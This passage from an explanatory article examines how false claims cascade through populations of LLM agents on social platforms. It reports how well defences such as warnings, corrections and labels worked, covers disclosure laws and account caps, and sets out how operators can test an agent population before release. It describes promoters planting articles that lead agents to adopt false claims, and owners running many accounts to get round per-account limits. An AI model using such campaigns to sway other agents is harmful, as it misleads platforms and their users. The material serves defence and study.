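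| Defence | Agents that accepted the claim | Claims that all five agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official" labels on genuine pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent, from round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

In the 1992 model, a weak fact-check can break a cascade. In this experiment, more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after the platform had sent each of them a correction. Besides seeing other agents' choices, they had read articles that looked like evidence. A platform also can't send a correction until someone finds out that the claim is false. Every claim in the experiment was false, so the results don't show whether agents would abandon true claims just as readily after a mistaken correction.

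A warning worked better in a different setting. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of three agents discuss questions after one or more of them had read a false passage. None of the agents was trying to mislead. When all three had read the passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points if the agents voted, and by up to 28 if the group used the last speaker's answer. With voting, the warning did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount when the passage was true.

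The two studies' results probably differ because of what the models already knew. Becker and colleagues' agents could often answer correctly without the passage, so a sceptical agent could rely on its own knowledge instead. Yu and colleagues' agents knew nothing about the invented subjects.

Timing also mattered. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the other agents had stated their answers. This never raised accuracy, and in two of nine tests it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points. When only one agent had read a false passage, the others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases if it spoke last, but in at most 17% if it spoke first. A platform that wants agents to doubt a post should therefore attach a warning before they respond to it.

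### Labels, limits and laws

Disclosure laws mainly aim to stop people from mistaking a program for a person. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both duties.

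These labelling rules do little for agents that read other agents' posts. An upvote or a plain reshare contains no new text to mark, and a label that says "AI" is useless where every account is an AI agent. To avoid counting the same judgement twice, an agent would need to know which accounts have the same owner or run on the same model. A platform could require owners to disclose this, but it would need a detector to catch those who lie, and the detector would also flag some honest accounts.

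Labels may work better as warnings than as endorsements. Yu and colleagues' "official" labels barely helped, but Banerjee and Moghaddas found that calling a claim's supporters unreliable raised Mistral-7B's adoption threshold to the top of the scale for every claim. Names can also mislead agents. In Li and colleagues' feed simulation, news posts shown under a celebrity's name with a verified badge got an estimated 2.7 times as many reshares as the same posts under the news outlet's name. A platform that shows names to agents therefore needs to prevent impersonation.

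Limits on activity are easier to enforce than honest disclosure. Moltbook's limit on new agents, for example, sharply reduced their first-day activity. But an owner can get round a per-account limit by opening more accounts, and Moltbook's owners had 88 agents each on average. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, 56 random sharers among 1,000 agents were enough to tip the post that was easiest to tip on the network with hubs. One owner with 88 agents could do that alone, while a cap of ten agents per owner would mean six owners had to work together.

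A cap on accounts would do much less against the kind of campaign that Yu and colleagues studied, in which the promoters' articles turn up in searches. Raising the number of promoters from one to five, against five honest agents, increased acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%.

### Testing a population before release

An operator can estimate much of the risk before its agents go online. It can start by measuring how likely an agent is to share a post when m of its k contacts have shared it, using the same prompt and feed format the agents will use online. It can use far fewer queries than Baumann and Starnini did by testing mainly the combinations of m and k that are common on its network, especially those with one or two sharers.

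Those few combinations need precise estimates of the chance that an agent reshares a post. When each reshare reaches 20 new agents, a post can take off once that chance passes 5%. With 200 queries, an estimate near 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to tell a post that will die out from one that can spread. With 2,000 queries, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points.

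The operator should also show each model the same large set of posts, without any sign of what other agents did, to check whether the models favour the same ones. If they do, mixing the models won't help much. In the earlier example where agents favour a tenth of posts, 200 queries per post would produce about 26 reshares for a favoured post and six for any other, so the favoured posts would be easy to find. Testing 1,000 posts this way takes 200,000 queries per model.

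Finally, the operator can run the whole population several times from the same starting posts, with scores visible in some runs and hidden in others. If the same posts become the most popular even when scores are hidden, the agents share a preference. If the most popular posts vary much more between runs when scores are visible, the agents are copying one another. The runs should use the planned mix of models and several population sizes, since some biases appear only in large groups. Planting a false claim and later correcting it would show how easily the population recovers.

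A few runs will usually miss rare events. If a large cascade happens once in 1,000 trials, as in Watts's simulations, 16 runs have only a 1.6% chance of producing one. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs. That many may be feasible only in a simplified simulation built from the measured responses, and such a simulation can be inaccurate when agents discuss posts as well as share them.

Outside researchers can test any model they can query, but they usually lack the platform's feeds, its network of followers and the owners' instructions. Model developers can measure their own models' preferences without knowing which other models will be on the network. Moltbook could record what each agent sees, but its agents run on their owners' computers, so it can't be sure which models they use. Meta would have all of this information for its planned network of Muse agents because it would run both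 the agents and the platform.
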